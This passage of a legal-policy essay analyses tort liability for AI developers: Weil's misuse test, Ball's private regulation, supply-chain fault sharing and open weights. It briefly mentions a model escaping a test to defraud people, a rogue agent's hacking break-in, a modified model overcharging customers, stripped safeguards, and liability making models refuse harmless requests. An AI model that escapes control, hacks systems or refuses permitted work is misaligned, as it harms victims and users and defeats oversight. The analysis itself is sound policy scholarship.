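Ball rejects liability for misuse more broadly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) compares AI to electricity and telephones. An electricity company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses its power to commit a crime, and the victims of a telephone scam cannot sue the phone company. Ball also argues that foreseeability would barely limit developers' liability, because intelligence is involved in everything people do. He imagines someone who finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should be held responsible for everything the apes do afterwards.

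This is a good argument against making developers pay for all misuse. It is weaker against Weil's first step, which requires the victim to identify a safeguard that would have prevented her injury. The comparison with phone companies also leaves out how much control AI developers have. Ball himself says that only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility for certain tasks, including resisting jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests. He agrees with Weil more closely about alignment failures, and thinks OpenAI should probably face liability if a model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers.

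His alternative is a voluntary system of private regulation. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit the developers that joined. In return, those developers would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse. The protection would cover ordinary carelessness but not recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

California's SB 813, a bill backed by Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, would have created a similar system. Weil objected mainly that every version of the bill extended the shield to claims by third parties. A customer can choose a developer whose regulator she trusts, knowing that she gives up her right to sue, but a pedestrian has no say in which driverless cars share the road with her. Weil pointed out that buyers may prefer a car that protects its passengers at the expense of other people, and a private regulator competing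 for business would have little reason to object.

Ball anticipates a race towards the most lenient regulator. Under his proposal, the government could revoke a lax regulator's licence, which would end the protection for every company it certified, so companies would have some reason to avoid a regulator with a bad reputation. But Weil doubts that officials could judge the private regulators well enough. If officials could easily tell whether a model was safe, they could enforce the standard directly, and if they could not, they would struggle to tell whether a regulator's standard was adequate. Weil suggested limiting the protection to claims by users and making uncertified companies strictly liable. The bill's backers showed some openness to the second idea, though Weil did not think it ever entered the bill.

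A simpler form of Ball's objection came up in the debate over SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. Opponents said that nobody would make a steak-knife manufacturer pay for a stabbing. Weil thinks the bill would not have imposed that kind of liability. Its final version largely restated the existing duty to take reasonable care, and Ball also distinguishes it from a strict liability bill. Weil's test would protect the knife maker too, since no reasonable safeguard stops a steak knife from cutting a person and the knife's benefits easily outweigh the harm from crimes committed with it. The comparison works less well for a developer that could easily have blocked a dangerous request.

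### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan accepts that developers should sometimes pay for misuse. He cites AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models, and calls a complete exemption for developers indefensible. But he thinks strict liability would suppress too many benefits. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread far more malware. He finds it implausible that the developer should pay in either case just for releasing the model.

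Weil's test would probably lead to the same result, since he does not want strict liability for capabilities that are useful to everyone and also help criminals a little. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree more about how to handle benefits that developers cannot charge for. In 2024, Weil proposed subsidies, such as grants, tax credits and prizes, while keeping developers liable for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles individual requests. Suppose a user asks for code that usually has an innocent purpose but could be used in an attack. If the developer would have to pay for the harm from an attack, it has a reason to make the model refuse, however large its subsidy. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and a legislature is unlikely to enact thousands of such subsidies.

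By 2025, Weil had largely accepted that misuse needed separate treatment. He still thought subsidies were generally a good way to address alignment failures, but worried that in misuse cases the benefits were too closely tied to the risks. Ramakrishnan's point about individual requests remains a problem for the second step, because a court would judge the release as a whole. Once a model failed the test, its developer would be strictly liable for the misuse that made the release too dangerous, and might refuse many harmless requests to avoid that liability.

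Ramakrishnan also considers limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Designing new pathogens would qualify and sending email would not, but he sees no clear place to draw the line. For example, a model might be able to attack power networks on its own, find flaws in sophisticated software, or find flaws only in simple software. He thinks courts could separate these cases only by judging how dangerous each capability is and whether there is a good reason to release it, which they could do more directly under negligence law. He adds that releasing a powerful hacking model may eventually be beneficial if criminals already have similar tools and defenders can use it to protect their systems.

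If courts used negligence law in that way, Ramakrishnan's approach would come close to Weil's second step. Releasing a model whose dangers outweighed its benefits would itself be careless. But Weil expects that judges in negligence cases won't ask whether a release was worthwhile, and his second step would require them to. Ramakrishnan may be right that negligence is flexible enough, but he also suggests that judges should perhaps dismiss many misuse claims early to protect useful capabilities. Victims would then depend on judges to decide which claims to examine more closely.

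### Misuse in the state bills and in Congress

The New York and Rhode Island bills that Weil helped design include neither step of the test and leave misuse to existing negligence and products liability law. Weil told Labenz that this was a political compromise, and that negligence might not be strong enough for misuse. Supporters of SB 1047 had emphasised misuse because the public could easily imagine it, and opponents had responded by comparing AI to knives and power tools. Weil found it much easier to defend the principle that a developer should pay when its system does something the user never intended.

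Some senators have since taken a broader approach. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican Josh Hawley proposed making developers pay for damage by their agents, saying "if you break it, you pay for it", according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. His call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

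Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* described the senators' aim as liability for misuse, but the main incident behind the hearing, the Hugging Face break-in, was not misuse in Weil's sense. A single rule for hacking would treat that break-in the same as an attack by a criminal who had jailbroken a model. Weil would impose strict liability for the break-in and apply his two-step test to the criminal's attack.

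Hawley's slogan suggests that developers should pay regardless of fault. But Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that he also wants product-liability standards for AI developers. Under those standards, a hacking victim could still lose a lawsuit if no safer design had been available.

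## Who pays along the supply chain, and what changes when the weights are open

The company that trains a model is often not the one that sells it to the public. On AXRP, the interviewer Daniel Filan asked Weil about a case in which company A trains a large model, company B fine-tunes it for a particular task, and company C deploys B's version, which then injures someone. Weil answered that the victim could potentially sue all three. Under his preferred rule, a judge would decide which steps were abnormally dangerous. A company that took such a step would be strictly liable, and the others would be liable only if they had been careless.

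Weil expects strict liability to fall mainly on frontier developers. He told The Cognitive Revolution that companies building applications on their models are doing ordinary software development, and that negligence law can deal with them. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, said many of these companies began as weekend projects and have hardly thought about misuse. A company like that may well be careless, but it may also have very little money, so it matters how much the victim can collect from others in the supply chain.

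### Dividing a $10 million fraud

Suppose a scammer uses a calling platform that runs on another company's model to cheat someone out of $10 million. A jury assigns 70% of the fault to the scammer, 20% to the platform and 10% to the model's developer. The scammer cannot pay. Assume the court allows a claim for purely financial loss, which negligence law often bars.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $10 million from any one defendant, but no more than that in total. A defendant that pays more than its share can sue the others for the excess, a claim called contribution. If the developer pays everything, and the court divides the scammer's unpaid $7 million share between the two companies in proportion to their fault, the platform ultimately pays about $6.7 million and the developer about $3.3 million. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own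 share, so the victim collects $3 million from the two companies and bears the other $7 million.

Weil overstated how common joint and several liability is when he said that most states use it. Many legislatures have limited the rule since the 1980s, and the Restatement (Third)'s 2000 volume on apportionment found no majority rule and set out five versions. California, for example, keeps joint liability for a victim's financial losses but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

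Section 14 of the same volume may matter more in a case like this. Under that section, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The table shows the most the victim could collect under each rule.

| Rule | From the platform alone | From the developer alone | From both together |
|---|---|---|---|
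| Joint and several liability | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Several liability | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Several liability with section 14 | $9 million | $8 million | $10 million |

Section 14 fits the first step of Weil's misuse test, where a company is liable because it left out a reasonable safeguard. It fits strict liability less well, since a company can be strictly liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil concedes that assigning percentages of fault makes less sense when liability does not depend on fault, but he would want a jury to do something similar.

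### What contracts can settle

For closed models, Weil would let the companies decide most of how to divide liability. A calling platform that sends requests to a developer's servers has agreed to the developer's terms, and the platform's customers have agreed to the platform's. Lawyers call this kind of direct contractual relationship privity. The law would set a default, such as joint and several liability, and the companies could then bargain over who pays. For example, the platform might promise to reimburse the developer for any claims over scams run by the platform's customers. Weil expects bargaining to put the cost on whichever company is best placed to bear it.

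These contracts do not bind the victim, who can still sue either company. A platform's promise to reimburse the developer is worth little if the platform has no money, so under joint and several liability the developer has a reason to check its customers or require them to carry insurance. Under pure several liability it has much less reason to do so, because the victim bears whatever the platform cannot pay.

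Open weights largely remove the option of dividing liability by contract. Anyone can download the model, and the developer may never learn who did. Weil says there is no privity, or direct contractual relationship, between the original developer and the people downstream. That is slightly too strong, since open models usually come with a licence. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, users promise to cover claims that third parties bring against Meta. But that promise is hard to enforce against an anonymous downloader, and many open models have licences that don't include one. A court would therefore have to divide the liability.

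### Which step added the danger

Weil would have the court look for whoever was "doing the dangerous thing" in the supply chain. He would place liability on those who introduce something new that makes the world significantly riskier, rather than on those who supply a commodity step that anyone could perform or buy off the shelf. More than one step may create such a risk, and he did not claim enough technical knowledge to say which ones usually do.

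Labenz thought the calling company should bear most of the responsibility for a scam that uses a cloned celebrity voice, because the company builds the service and connects it to the telephone network. Weil's question leads to the same answer if many developers sell models that can hold a phone conversation but few companies let strangers clone a famous voice and call any number. Weil added that the case against the developer of a closed model would be much stronger if the developer could have detected and stopped the scam.

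The question is harder to apply when the dangerous service is common. Labenz had cloned the same voices on several platforms, and each could argue that it added nothing distinctive because its rivals offered the same thing. A court should reject that excuse because, as Weil says, a whole industry can be careless under negligence law.

In Labenz's second case, someone fine-tunes an open image or video generator, which removes its safeguards. Another person uses the new version to make a deepfake of a celebrity without her consent, and she loses her endorsement deals. Weil first doubted whether anyone would be liable. Ordinary negligence does not cover this kind of loss, so the celebrity would need a defamation claim, and the person who posted the deepfake might argue that it was protected speech.

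If her claim succeeded, the person who posted the deepfake would be liable, and the court would then consider the rest of the chain. If anyone with a little skill can remove the safeguards, many people could have done the fine-tuning, and it was the original release that made the deepfake possible. This is so even though the fine-tuner seems to have done the dangerous thing, since the original model might have refused. Asking Weil's question therefore tends to lead back to the original developer in such cases, unless equally capable generators were already available.

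### Releasing the weights

Safeguards on open models are usually easy to remove. Ramakrishnan explains that a closed developer can watch for suspicious requests, check a user's age or profession before unlocking some capabilities, and suspend accounts. An open developer gives up that control and cannot recall the copies. People with modest technical skill can then retrain the model to drop its refusals, and researchers have not yet succeeded in building safeguards that survive retraining. Testing before release has limits too, because people often discover afterwards how to get more out of a model with a little fine-tuning or extra software.

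This leaves little for the first step of Weil's misuse test to cover. The most effective precaution is to keep the weights private, at least for a while. Ramakrishnan describes arrangements in which trusted researchers receive the weights while the public uses the model only through the developer's servers. Operators of critical infrastructure might also get a model early, to fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers can use the model. A victim could argue that a careful developer would have taken one of these precautions, but Weil expects courts in negligence cases not to question the decision to release.

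Products liability may not help the victim either. Weil says it does not cover free models, but Ramakrishnan thinks a court could arguably treat a free release as commercial distribution if the company gives the model away to increase demand for something else it sells. A release with no commercial motive would almost certainly fall outside products liability.

Giving a model away is not a defence to negligence. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi argues that the assumed immunity of open-source developers draws on a discredited theory that once protected charities from tort suits. Choi thinks the liability rule should not depend on whether a model is open.

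Weil does take the benefits of openness into account, because many of them go to people other than the developer. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, which they generally cannot do through a developer's servers. Open models may also make other companies less dependent on a few large laboratories. Ramakrishnan adds that American open models could extend American influence abroad, although a hostile government could use the same weights to strengthen its military. A developer that gives its model away earns little from these benefits, so it might keep a useful model closed if it had to pay for all misuse. Weil therefore called liability for all misuse of open weights "plausible" but made it depend on the size of the benefits.

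Subsidies may be more practical for releases of open weights than for a model's answers to individual requests. Weil proposed subsidies in 2024, and Ramakrishnan objected that they would have to be impossibly fine-grained. But releasing a set of weights is a single public decision, and a government could pay for it directly, though it would still have to estimate what the release was worth.

### When a stranger has modified the model

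Weil's strict liability rule for alignment failures does not depend on the benefits of openness, so it would also cover developers of open models. The 2025 New York and Rhode Island bills do not apply that rule if an intermediary who modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists both states among those that have tried to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification. That is a poor description of the bills Weil worked on, because they leave misuse to existing law, and a malicious modification ends the new liability they create for developers.

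Suppose an anonymous user downloads a model, removes its safety training and uploads the result. A small shop uses this version to handle orders, and it starts charging customers for things they never bought. The shop had no reason to expect this. The uploader did not want it to happen, but someone who removes a model's safety training can reasonably anticipate bad behaviour, so the developer would escape strict liability and the customers would have a claim against a person they cannot find. If the uploader had only compressed the model to run on cheaper computers, the developer would probably remain liable, but the customers would still have to prove what an unknown person could have anticipated.

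The clause works better for closed models, because the developer usually knows who modified the model and can bargain with them over the risk. For open models, it protects a developer whose decision to release the weights made the modification possible. Legislators could instead keep the developer liable unless it identifies a culpable modifier who can pay. Victims would be better off, but open releases, including useful ones, would become more expensive.

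### If a similar model is already available

A developer might respond that criminals could have used another model anyway. If an equally capable open model is already online, releasing another one gives most criminals little they could not already download.

A release that moved the open frontier forward would add more risk. Suppose open models are six months behind closed ones at hacking. An open model that closed this gap would give attackers new tools six months early, and defenders would lose that time to prepare. A sensible liability rule would therefore reflect that the first open model with a dangerous ability adds far more risk than the fifth.

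The availability of other models also affects factual causation. If an attacker would have done the same damage with another model, releasing this one seems to fail the but-for test. Courts do not always accept the argument that the harm would have happened anyway. A gunman is liable for a killing even if a second gunman was waiting to do it. But a developer is further from the harm than a gunman, so the argument might well persuade a judge.

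A lawsuit would be hard to win even if an attacker relied on an open model. The victim may never learn which model it was, and the developer will argue that she should have secured her systems. Courts have sometimes helped plaintiffs who cannot identify the manufacturer. Ramakrishnan points to the litigation over DES, a drug once prescribed to pregnant women, in which courts let victims recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. That approach fits open models less well, because they differ in ability and nobody knows what share of criminal use each one has.

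The spread of similar models may also undermine strict liability. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers. He cites an April 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that open Chinese models would match the hacking ability of the company's newest model within a year and a half. Weil could reply that only a few companies train such models, even if many people run them.

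### Developers in other countries

Some prominent open models come from China, including the Kimi models from Beijing-based Moonshot AI. An American victim would first need a court with jurisdiction over the developer. In J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's suit against an English manufacturer that had sold its machines through an American distributor. A company that only posts weights online has arguably done even less to target a particular state, though selling access to customers there would strengthen the victim's case for jurisdiction.

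Even if she won, she might not collect. Chinese courts have enforced a few American money judgments since 2017, but she could not count on them to enforce hers, especially for punitive damages. She could also sue in China. Weil looked into Chinese tort law before speaking to The Cognitive Revolution and found broadly similar principles, but lower damages for pain and suffering and fewer lawyers who work for a share of the award.

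A strict American rule would therefore fall mainly on American developers. If they stopped releasing open models, attackers could still use Chinese models, and American researchers would have to rely on them more. American companies that host Kimi for customers can be sued in American courts and could filter requests, but an attacker can run the model on his own machines.

Weil pointed out that people can cite competition with China as an objection to any domestic AI rule. In 2025 he thought that America had a significant lead and that export controls would probably widen it. Clark's forecast suggests that any lead in hacking ability, at least, may not last long.

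### Judging each release under negligence law

Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence law for open releases. The duty of care does not require a sale, so it covers free models whatever the developer's motive. In one of his examples, a developer releases a model without adequately testing whether it encourages self-harm, and a teenager downloads it and hurts himself after talking to it. The developer could be liable unless the court made an exception on policy grounds.

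Weil is more lenient toward developers when someone else modifies the model badly. If a developer supplies weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, he thinks the university may be liable for a wrong diagnosis, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. He compares this to courts' reluctance to hold the maker of a sound component strictly liable when another manufacturer builds it into a defective product. The comparison is convincing for a university the developer has chosen to work with, but less convincing for a public release, where the developer can be almost certain that somebody will remove the safeguards.

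Courts applying negligence law could also consider which models were already available and whether a slower release would have given defenders time to prepare. But with open weights, the decision to release is nearly the only one that matters, so negligence law works only if judges are willing to examine that decision. If Weil is right that they will not, a developer that tested its model properly could release almost anything, and a victim who could not find the criminal or whoever modified the model would usually get nothing.
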